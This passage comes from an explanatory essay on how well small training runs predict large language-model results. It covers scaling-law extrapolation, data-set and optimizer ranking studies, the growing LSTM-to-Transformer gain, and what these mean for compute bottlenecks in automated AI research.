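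The advice about balance was also a harder problem than OpenAI's later forecast. To forecast GPT-4, the developers had to extend one curve for one recipe. To choose a balance, they would need to know what happens with other amounts of text. The usual formula for this is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the irreducible loss. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, point out a problem when all the small runs use the same number of tokens per parameter, *k*. If *α* and *β* are nearly equal, as they often are, the formula reduces to

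*L* ≈ *E* + (*A* + *B*/*k*^*α*)/*N*^*α*.

The researcher can then estimate the sum in brackets from the runs, but not how much of it comes from *A* and how much from *B*. They could forecast a larger run with the same ratio quite well without knowing whether another ratio would be better.

### Test scores

Developers want to know what a model can do, which a forecast of its loss does not directly show. Suppose a small model answering a multiple-choice question with four options gives the right answer a probability of 30% and no other answer more than 25%. A larger model gives the right answer 35% but one of the wrong answers 40%. The larger model gives the right answer a higher probability, yet it gets the question wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty of forecasting multiple-choice scores to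 the probability that models give to wrong answers.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often scores follow a simple trend by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. On 18 of them (39%), scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied too much, showed no trend, or suddenly jumped.

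The result for a task could also depend on the experiment's setup. Two studies had ten tasks in common, and three of these followed different trends in each. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved smoothly in one study but rose and fell in the other, which used fewer answer choices. The BoolQ test seemed to have no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which of two training datasets seemed to give better scores at the same loss.

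The 39% comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might make more tasks predictable. Some of the irregular tasks may have been too hard for the models, but that explanation does not help a researcher who has only small models.

Two-stage forecasts try to get around this problem. The version in *Signal and Noise* (2025) first uses model size and the amount of text to forecast the task loss, which measures how well the model predicts the correct answers. It then converts the task loss into a score with an S-shaped curve. For a test with four answer choices, the curve might be

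score = 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(10(*L* − 1))).

| Task loss | Score |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 25% |
| 1.4 | 26% |
| 1.2 | 34% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 91% |

When a model's task loss falls from 1.6 to 1.4, its score rises by about one point, which is hard to distinguish from luck on a test of 1,000 questions. The task loss shows the progress much more clearly. But the researcher also needs to know where the score curve rises, and can't learn this from small models that score 25 or 26%. Errors in the forecast task loss also cause larger errors in the forecast score where the curve is steep. If the forecast task loss is 1.05 and the true value is 1.00, the forecast score is nine points too low.

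Marin fitted the missing part of the curve to models from outside the project. It used the two stages to forecast scores on HumanEval, MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). Its models stayed near chance on such tests below about 10²¹ FLOP, even while the probabilities they gave to correct answers improved smoothly. Marin reports the 0.2% error for the loss but gives no comparable figure for the scores. Meta also used a two-stage method to forecast Llama 3.1 405B's score on a set of science questions. The forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude and was only slightly too low.

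*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* skips the first stage and fits scores directly to training compute. It finds that a two-parameter formula works well if the ratio of training tokens to model parameters is fixed. The experiments used models with up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion training tokens.

The range of such forecasts is less certain. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tried to forecast how often the largest Pythia model would solve problems, using only models trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful when those models had at least about 1% of the largest model's compute. Below that level, the errors grew and the fitted formula became unreliable. If frontier models behave the same way, forecasting their scores would take experiments with about 1% of their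 compute, much more than OpenAI needed to forecast GPT-4's loss. For a 90-day run, an experiment of that size would occupy the whole cluster for about 22 hours, or a tenth of it for nine days.

However, researchers may not need to forecast scores to improve a model. Lourie and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even when their sizes and architectures differ. A new architecture that reaches a given loss with less compute should therefore also reach the corresponding abilities with less compute, including abilities that nobody has forecast. This argument fails when researchers change the training data, because two models with the same loss may then have different abilities. Lourie and colleagues concede that small experiments can predict the results of large runs only to a limited extent in such cases.

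## DataDecide and optimizer tests: choosing between recipes at small scale

Most choices in AI research do not require forecasting a large model's exact score. A researcher choosing between two data sets mainly needs to know which will produce the better large model. A small proxy experiment can answer this if the data set that produces the better small model also produces the better large one.

A method can forecast scores badly and still rank data sets correctly, or the reverse. Suppose large models trained on data sets A and B would score 62% and 60%, and two methods try to predict those scores from small runs.

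| | A | B | Error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 62% | 60% | | A |
| First method | 52% | 50% | 10 points | A, correct |
| Second method | 60.9% | 61.1% | 1.1 points | B, wrong |

An error that affects both options equally cancels out when they are compared, but a much smaller error that affects them differently can reverse their order if the options are close.

### How often small models pick the better data

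Laboratories rarely find out whether they chose the right data, because they train a large model only on the data they chose. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 data sets. Some of the data sets were well-known collections of web text, and others were variants with stricter filters, different mixtures or one source removed. The team, led from the Allen Institute for AI, trained each combination of size and data set with three random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the text. This produced 1,050 models and took about 820,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips.

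One data set counted as better than another if the largest models trained on it had a higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests. The 25 data sets form 300 pairs, and decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the same data set comes out ahead with small models as with the largest ones. Guessing would give 50%. Models with 150 million parameters reached about 80%, using about 2% of the compute of the largest models.

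Each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points to decision accuracy. For the same compute, stopping a larger model early ranked the datasets about as well as training a smaller one to completion. Small runs saved less in serial steps than in compute. A 150-million-parameter run still made 38,000 updates, over half as many as the largest run, though each update required far less computation.

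Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes and ranking the data sets by the extrapolated scores. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the data sets at one size. This is surprising, because a fitted curve can in principle show that models trained on one data set improve faster with size and will overtake those trained on another, while results at a single size cannot. But even when it included every size below the target, the standard fit missed the final scores by an average of 3.1 percentage points, enough to reverse the order of two similar data sets.

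The 80% figure suggests that few data sets truly changed rank between 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The measured curves often crossed, but the researchers found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. On most tests, the largest models' scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some data sets.

The largest models each used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP of training compute. Llama 3.1 405B, a frontier model, used about 54,000 times as much. Going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters increases compute by only a factor of 50.

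Some rankings hold across a larger gap in model size. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) fitted formulas to 512 runs of models with 1 million parameters, each trained on a different mixture of sources. Even the simplest formula ordered more than 85% of pairs of mixtures correctly at 1 billion parameters, though only 64 mixtures were available for that check. No one seems to have published a test like DataDecide with much larger target models. Two papers that propose new prediction methods, *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), still use DataDecide's 1-billion-parameter models as the target.

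### The learning rate can decide the winner

Researchers usually train every small model with the same settings to keep the comparison fair. But the best learning rate depends on the data, and whoever trains the large model will tune the rate to the chosen data set. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on a popular collection of web text and on a version with more of the repeated text removed. The original collection produced the better model at one learning rate, but the other version did at a slightly higher rate.

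They explain the reversal with an approximation for a single update. With learning rate *η*, the update lowers the loss on test text by about

*aη* − *bη*²/2.

Here *a* measures how well the update's direction suits the test text, and *b* measures how quickly the benefit fades as the step gets longer. In an invented example, data set A has *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, and data set B has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 2.

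| Learning rate | Reduction in loss with A | Reduction in loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.0089 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. The models learn less, but their ranking is more stable. To test this, they compared 23 data sets using models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and tuned the large models separately for each data set. The work took more than 20,000 training runs.

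At the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. At low learning rates, it was above 0.92. If the losses are roughly normally distributed, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 correspond to about 78% and 88% of pairs of data sets in the right order. At the usual rates, a team that tried only the top few data sets at full size could end up with a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best available.

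The formula does not explain why testing at low learning rates works. In the invented example, training at the best learning rate for each data set would lower the loss by 0.125 with A and 0.20 with B, but a test at a very low rate would favor A. The case for low rates therefore rests on the experiments and a proof for a much simpler type of model. The experiments used each piece of text only once, and Wang and colleagues leave repeated text to future work.

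They also criticise DataDecide for using the same settings for every data set, even in its large models. Its 80% figure measures how well small models predict large models that were not tuned to their data, and it could be different for tuned models.

### Noisy tests

Small runs can also misrank data because a model's test scores go up and down between saved versions, even near the end of training. The Allen Institute's *Signal and Noise* compares this variation with the differences between models. It defines signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few saved versions, with both divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise accounted for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

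Researchers can raise this ratio by comparing models by task loss, which reflects the probability a model gives to the correct answers, instead of by the number of answers they get right. The next table shows how often researchers would choose the better data set using each measure on 150-million-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Usual score | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 51% | 90% |
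| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46% | 77% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74% | 96% |
| All 30 benchmarks combined | 77% | 84% |

Some of this gain arises because the paper uses the same measure for the small and large models, which makes prediction easier. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether one measure of small models could predict a different measure of large ones. On two programming benchmarks, the small models' probabilities predicted with about 80% accuracy which data would make large models solve more problems. On two mathematics benchmarks, they were little better than guessing unless the researchers also judged the large models by probability. A laboratory that wants its large model to solve more mathematics problems would still lack a good small-scale test.

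Probabilities do work for MMLU, HumanEval and several other benchmarks, where Magnusson and colleagues got more than 80% of decisions right with 0.01% of the target model's compute, roughly enough to train a 10-million-parameter model.

*Signal and Noise* describes two more ways to raise decision accuracy. Averaging each model's score over its last few saved versions raised it by 2.4 percentage points on the combined benchmarks. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratio raised it by 2.6 points on MMLU. Neither method needs a longer training run, because researchers can apply both to models they have already saved.

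Better measurement won't help if the best choice really changes with size. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicts such a change for mixtures of high- and lower-quality text when the total supply is fixed at 500 billion tokens. By its formula, the best mixture has more high-quality text for small models and short runs, and more variety for large models and long runs. One likely reason is that a long run would have to repeat the best text many times. The mixture chosen with the formula beat three others in a test with 2.5 billion parameters, but this is limited support for a trend across sizes.

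### Faster optimizers and unfair comparisons

Poor tuning has also misled researchers who compare optimizers, the methods that calculate each change to the parameters. AdamW has been the standard choice for years, and many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. (A speed-up of 1.4 here means that AdamW would need 1.4 times as much text to reach the same loss.)

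In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. For models up to about 500 million parameters, they tuned each optimizer by changing one setting at a time until no change helped. They then used trends in the best settings to choose settings for the largest model.

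Much of the claimed advantage came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Many earlier papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. On a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer no better than AdamW could therefore look twice as fast if its developers had tuned only their own method.

With fair tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and calculate their changes together, whereas AdamW scales each parameter's change separately. Their speedup over AdamW fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where it no longer improved benchmark scores. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

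The ranking of the optimizers also depended on how long training lasted. Muon was best with up to 80 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at 160. Comparing optimizers partway through a run was also unreliable, because their loss curves could cross as the learning rate fell towards the end. This is a problem for Eth and Davidson's idea of stopping each experiment as soon as the answer is clear, although stopping early did work for comparing data in DataDecide.

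### Does the advantage really shrink?

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that the larger models in such tests had poor settings. They adjusted the learning rate to the size of the model with rules like those of muTransfer, and also adjusted weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero at each update. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a third method, Shampoo, stayed nearly 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect rules, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew.

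As with loss forecasts, a small error in the loss matters a great deal here. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, so poorly chosen settings that raise a large model's loss by 2% would hide the whole advantage.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the 2025 comparison, replaced weight decay with a rule that holds the overall size of each parameter matrix constant. This raised Muon's advantage at 1.2 billion parameters from about 10% to between 20 and 30%. At 8 billion parameters, the new version of Muon finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but this was a single comparison with settings chosen by hand.

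*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested larger models, with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters (3 billion and 8 billion active per token). Muon matched or beat AdamW on both. The runs used up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 70 times as much as the largest in DataDecide but less than 1/700 of what Llama 3.1 405B used. The results do not directly refute the prediction for 7 billion parameters, because it assumed a different architecture and only 20 tokens per parameter. The smaller model trained on 3 trillion tokens, or 1,000 per active parameter, and the matrix methods gained more from longer training in the 2025 tests.

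Still, the small tests appear to have ranked Muon and AdamW correctly, even though their estimates of Muon's advantage varied widely. The developers of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, also chose a variant of Muon. A laboratory would have done better to trust the ranking than the extrapolated curve. However, later training can change the ranking. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that the better optimizer after fine-tuning depends on the amount of text used in pretraining.

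Most of these speed-ups are measured by the amount of training text rather than by training time. Muon does more calculation per update than AdamW, and *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found AdamW ahead on small language models when it measured training time. Muon's standard code spent over half of that time on the optimizer's own calculations. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested diffusion models, a type often used to generate images, with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. It similarly found that Muon made more progress per update, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses sooner. By contrast, Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that cut the extra calculation to less than 10%.

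Muon may still shorten large runs by making larger batches worthwhile. Xiaomi hoped for this when it chose a Muon variant for reinforcement learning. In the pretraining runs of *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Muon kept improving as batches grew, while AdamW did not.

### Five choices in a row

A finished recipe combines many choices, so mistakes can add up. If each choice is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting five choices right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 88%, roughly the rate with low learning rates, the chance is 53%.

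These figures overstate the harm if most of the mistakes are between nearly equal options. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an example. The two best data recipes for fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model changed places at 7 billion parameters, but their scores there were 51.92 and 51.90, so a researcher who picked the wrong one would lose almost nothing.

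Suppose half of all choices are clear, with the better option saving 20% of the compute, and the other half are near ties, where it saves 2%. Small runs identify the better option every time in the clear choices and 60% of the time in the near ties. That is 80% overall, so the chance of five correct choices in a row is still 33%. But mistakes over five choices would waste only about 2% of the compute on average. If the 20% error rate applied equally to both kinds of choice, mistakes would waste about 11%.

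Real errors can be more harmful, as Wang and colleagues' loss of more than 0.25 shows. They may also be correlated. If small models overvalue high-quality text, a team that uses them to choose five successive filters could make the same mistake five times. Training two larger models in parallel, one with the old recipe and one with the finished recipe, could reveal the problem after a single long wait, but would not show which of the five choices caused it.

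## From LSTM to Transformer: improvements whose benefit grows with scale

New optimizers at first seemed to lose their advantage as models grew, but some improvements help more at larger sizes. The move from LSTMs to Transformers, probably the most important change in language models of the past decade, cuts the compute a very small model needs by a factor of about six and, by extrapolation, the compute a large model needs by a factor of thousands. A team that tests such a change at one small size will badly underestimate it, though it may notice the gain growing if it tests several sizes.

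### The two architectures

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, was a leading design for language models before 2017. It processes a text one token at a time and carries a memory, a fixed-length list of numbers, from each token to the next. At every step it calculates weights between 0 and 1, called gates, that set how much of the old memory to keep, how much to add from the new token and how much to use for the next prediction. Information from the start of a long passage can affect a later prediction only if it stays in the memory through every step in between.

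The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, has no running memory of this kind. Its attention layers let each token draw directly on every earlier token. The number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the passage's length, but none of them has to wait for the previous token to be processed. In training on a passage of 1,000 tokens, an LSTM layer takes 1,000 steps in order, while a Transformer layer processes all positions at once, so each update needs far fewer serial steps. Comparing the two architectures by FLOP leaves out the time this saves.

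### The gain at different scales

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how the Transformer's advantage changes with scale. It uses the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. Earlier studies usually treated this gain as fixed for each method. An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain changes with the amount of training compute.

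The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same collection of web text. Each run used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, though the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, and each full series of sizes took about 12 hours.

To each series they fitted the kind of curve that OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's loss *L* from training compute *C*, here with an irreducible loss of 1.9:

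*L* = 1.9 + *A*/*C*^*a*.

The exponent *a* was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. To match the loss of a Transformer trained with compute *C*, the LSTM needs compute that grows as *C*^(0.093/0.067), or about *C*^1.39. The Transformer's advantage is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to *C*, which grows as *C*^0.39. Each tenfold increase in *C* therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

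In the first version of the paper, the gain was 6.3 for a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 for one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶. A revision in 2026 raised these figures to 7.9 and 29.

The higher figure, a 26-fold gain, is less certain than the lower one because it relies on extrapolating the fitted LSTM curve. An LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the larger Transformer, at least eight times the compute used for any LSTM in the original experiments. The lower figure doesn't require extrapolation, since the training curves directly show a gain of 5.9.

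### Two changes account for most of the total

Gundlach and colleagues also took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and undid newer design choices one at a time. The gains were modest.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each part of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 (1.87 in the first version) |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | 1.44 |
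| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

Even these overstate what the changes achieved together. When the team undid four of them at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives about 3.5 times. An old component may work badly in a modern model because the other components no longer suit it. So a researcher who tests changes one at a time can misjudge their combined value even at a fixed scale.

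The older type of Transformer improved with compute almost as fast as the modern one, with an exponent of 0.089 compared with 0.093, so the paper treats the four changes as scale-independent. But experiments this small leave some doubt. If the difference in exponents is real and persists, the combined gain would grow by a factor of about 2.3 between 10¹⁵ and 10²³ FLOP.

To estimate the total gain for large models, the team extended its curves to the compute of notable models in later years. It included a factor of 2 from the literature for mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It also calculated the gain from the better balance between model size and amount of training text that DeepMind recommended in 2022.

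| Source of the gain | At 2025 compute (first version) | At 2023 compute (revision) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 846 | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and text | nearly 10 | 3.7 |
| Everything else | about 2.6 | about 2.6 |
| Total | 21,400 | 3,360 |

The third row is the total divided by the product of the first two. Because the factors multiply, the paper compares their logarithms. By that measure, the first two changes account for 91% of the total in the first version and 88% in the revision. The 2025 column is for 2 × 10²³ FLOP, only about 1/190 of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

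Anson Ho, who discussed the first version in Epoch AI's newsletter, called the extrapolation heroic because it extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. According to the revised paper, the extrapolated total of 3,360 would fall to 485 if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller and rise to 35,860 if it were 25% larger, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged.

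The gap could partly reflect tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture and checked that a second LSTM layer did not help. Still, if their other settings suited small LSTMs better than large ones, the LSTM curve would look too flat and the Transformer's advantage would appear to grow faster than it really does.

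### What small runs would have revealed

A laboratory that compared the two architectures only at 10¹⁵ FLOP would have measured a roughly sixfold gain and missed the prospect of a gain in the thousands at larger scales. It would still have chosen the Transformer. Even with the older components, the Transformer beat the LSTM by a factor of 4.7 in the first version of the paper, while no other change in the table reached 2. But the laboratory would have underestimated the Transformer's value, which matters if a new architecture requires months of engineering.

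A second size would have corrected much of this error. Between 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the original gain rose from 6.3 to 26, roughly as *C*^0.42. Extending that trend to 10²³ FLOP gives

26 × (10²³ / (3 × 10¹⁶))^0.42 ≈ 14,000.

The revised figures of 7.9 and 29 give about 9,000. These forecasts use the same experiments as the paper's totals, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. But the forecasts show that a laboratory could have noticed the growing advantage from a set of runs that took half a day, and then tested it at a larger size.

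Gundlach and colleagues already knew which architecture had succeeded and how to train it well. A researcher with a new idea has to test an early version, whose poor settings might hide both the gain and its growth with scale.

The balance between model size and the amount of training text is a harder case because its gain does not follow a simple trend. The paper derives a formula for how much compute is saved by following DeepMind's advice on this balance instead of the earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues. The next table gives the formula's results at four scales.

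| Training compute | Gain from the better balance |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.8 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7.3 |

The two recipes happen to recommend nearly the same balance of model size and training text around 10¹⁹ FLOP, then diverge at larger scales. A team that compared them only at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP would therefore wrongly conclude that the gain was disappearing. It could detect the later divergence by varying model size and the amount of text separately in the small runs, then fitting both terms of the loss formula.

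### The XLab study

A team at XLab, the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, was more pessimistic about small experiments. It divided improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt until a model is large. The team tested several improvements on a scaled-down GPT-2.

Josephson, who helped run the study, says the model had about 165 million parameters. Three methods that the team classed as compute-independent produced a combined gain of about 3.5. They were layer normalisation (which keeps signals within a stable range), rotary encoding, and FlashAttention (which reduces the movement of data within a chip). Multi-query attention, a supposedly compute-dependent method that saves memory, produced no gain.

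The individual results show that a FLOP count can miss savings in time. Foley, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-e Guess* a gain of 0.7 to 0.8 for FlashAttention, which would make it worse than the baseline. They estimated compute partly from how busy the chips were, and FlashAttention kept them busier, which raised the estimate. Yet it shortened training from 330 minutes to 250 with the same final loss.

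Josephson concludes that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain from better algorithms, but the team's experiments cannot establish this. They show that some methods do not help small models. The evidence that these methods help large models comes from other papers, as Josephson acknowledges. For the Transformer, Foley and colleagues used the translation results in the original 2017 paper, where one Transformer matched earlier systems with about 1/23 of their compute and a larger one did so with about 1/52.

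Those two results also provide a rough check on the growing advantage over LSTMs. The Transformers used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Extrapolating the trend from 6.3 to 26 to those scales gives gains of roughly 190 and 420, about eight times the published ones. The comparison is loose because the task was translation and at least one rival was an ensemble of a different type of network. Even so, the discrepancy is a reason to treat the larger extrapolations with caution.

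A revised version of the XLab study tested models of two sizes, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell from 3.48 in the smaller model to 1.80 in the larger, which undermines the claim that these methods work equally well at every scale. Multi-query attention and sparse attention, which limits the tokens each token can draw on, hurt the smaller model but had almost no effect on the larger. This fits the claim that some methods need scale. However, two sizes so close together are weak evidence for either trend.

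Josephson's stronger reply to Davidson, who doubts that progress depends on near-frontier runs, is that a leading laboratory's small experiments may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. At the speed Meta achieved, 100 such chips perform about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP in a week. That is less than a thousandth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, but about 800,000 times the 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP at which the Transformer's gain was 26. A laboratory can therefore look for scale-dependent improvements without extrapolating nearly as far as Gundlach and colleagues did. Each test still takes a week unless the laboratory uses more chips.

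### Trial runs before GPT-4.5

People who train large models also report the opposite problem, improvements that work only at small scale. Ho reports for Epoch AI that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Testing an idea at a larger size protects a laboratory against this error but takes longer. The laboratory may still reject an idea that would have worked at a larger size, because it will seldom repeat a failed small experiment there. Ho suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback and training in step-by-step reasoning would probably have been a waste of time with a model like GPT-2. Researchers could have thought of both ideas then, but they needed much more capable models to see their value.

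OpenAI's preparations for GPT-4.5 show how much checking a developer may consider necessary. In a recorded discussion from 2025, members of the team said they began work about a year before training started. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes with quotations from the recording, they added features in a careful order and used scaling studies to check that each one's benefit persisted. Another set of notes, *gpt 4.5*, quotes them as saying that they had "a number of very large de-risking runs", trial runs meant to expose problems before the main one.

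Some parts of the model still scaled differently than the team expected. The team also started the run with known problems unsolved, because fixing them all first would have delayed it too long. Hardware failures were frequent at the start because the chips were new and the team did not yet know all the ways they could fail. No single cluster was large enough, so the team had to spread training over several.

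One fault caused a crash only once in every hundred or thousand updates. When the team voted on the likely cause of several apparently separate problems, the correct explanation received the fewest votes. It was a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the widely used software library that the training program used. The bug affected code that most users never run, and Deciphr AI quotes an engineer saying that fixing it resolved all the symptoms.

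Such a fault can easily go unnoticed in smaller runs. Suppose a bug has the same small chance of being triggered by each token, and crashes the main run about once every 1,000 updates. A trial with batches a hundredth of the size would crash about once every 100,000 updates, and many trials finish long before that. Automated researchers might spot the bug by reading the code. If they missed it beforehand, they would have to wait for the large run to crash, though they might then find the cause within minutes.

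Most of these were engineering faults rather than mistaken ideas about how models learn, so they provide little evidence about how well small runs predict the value of an improvement. But they show that good engineers can shorten a large run while it is running. *gpt 4.5* quotes a team member who recalls that the estimated time to completion started at around two years and fell to something manageable as the team solved the problems.

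### Better data as a rival explanation

Software progress may depend less on scale if much of it comes from better training data. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, it would have fallen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that changes in architecture could explain so much, since the two models are not very different in design.

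Following the researcher Beren Millidge, Ho attributes a large part of the gain to data. Developers used to train on web text with little selection. They now filter it heavily, choose the mixture with care and add text written by other models. They also spend billions of dollars a year on data. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. (This leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so part of the saving comes from the way researchers count.)

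Capabilities also improved in the year before Ho wrote, although training compute grew little. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very rapid progress. Ho thinks both explanations matter but is not convinced that either accounts for all of the progress.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They cite one study in which the efficiency of most common web data sets differed by no more than a factor of 3, though the developers of a new data set claimed a tenfold gain. Their revised total of 3,360 is about a seventh of an earlier estimate based on published models, which was 22,000 for the same period. Better data could explain some of that gap.

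Gundlach and colleagues' account also has difficulty explaining progress at a fixed, small scale. Cunningham and colleagues attribute to algorithms a 700-fold fall since 2019 in the time needed to match GPT-2's loss, but that fall began after the Transformer had replaced the LSTM. The other changes in Gundlach and colleagues' total come to a factor of about 2.6, and the gain from a better balance of model size and training text is moderate for small models. The rest must come from something Gundlach and colleagues did not test, such as better data, newer optimizers or more efficient use of chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller measure would account for how gains depend on scale.

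The distinction matters most if the stock of chips stops growing. Over the past decade, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew each year because developers trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this effect would make software measured against an LSTM appear to improve by about 63% a year even if nobody invented anything. In a software intelligence explosion, training compute could not keep growing as it has, so this source of progress would largely end, and automated researchers would have to replace it with new discoveries.

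Ho therefore considers an explosion less likely than he did before studying the evidence, but he still gives about a 15% chance to a software gain of five orders of magnitude in a single year. Laboratories might find improvements that help greatly at today's scale, or make rapid progress through better data and better reinforcement learning tasks. Progress in those areas may depend less on ever larger runs, though Ho notes that improvements in data could depend on scale too.

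Shortening large runs also sacrifices more when an improvement's benefit grows with scale. Suppose a laboratory has just found an improvement that scales as the Transformer did against the LSTM. If it cuts a run to a tenth of its length, it uses a tenth of the compute, and the gain from the improvement also shrinks by a factor of 2.4. The old method would therefore need only about 1/24 as much compute to match the shorter run as to match the longer one.

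## Whitfill and Wu's estimate: does research need experiments near frontier size?

The pace of a software intelligence explosion depends on how far extra labour can substitute for extra compute. If researchers can learn what they need only from runs close in size to the largest, a fixed stock of chips limits the number of those runs, and additional researchers would mostly wait for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data from four laboratories, and got opposite answers depending on whether they measured compute or the number of experiments.

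### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula. For AI research, let *L* be labour, *K* the compute for experiments and *Y* the pace of software progress, each as a multiple of its present level. Then

*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*),

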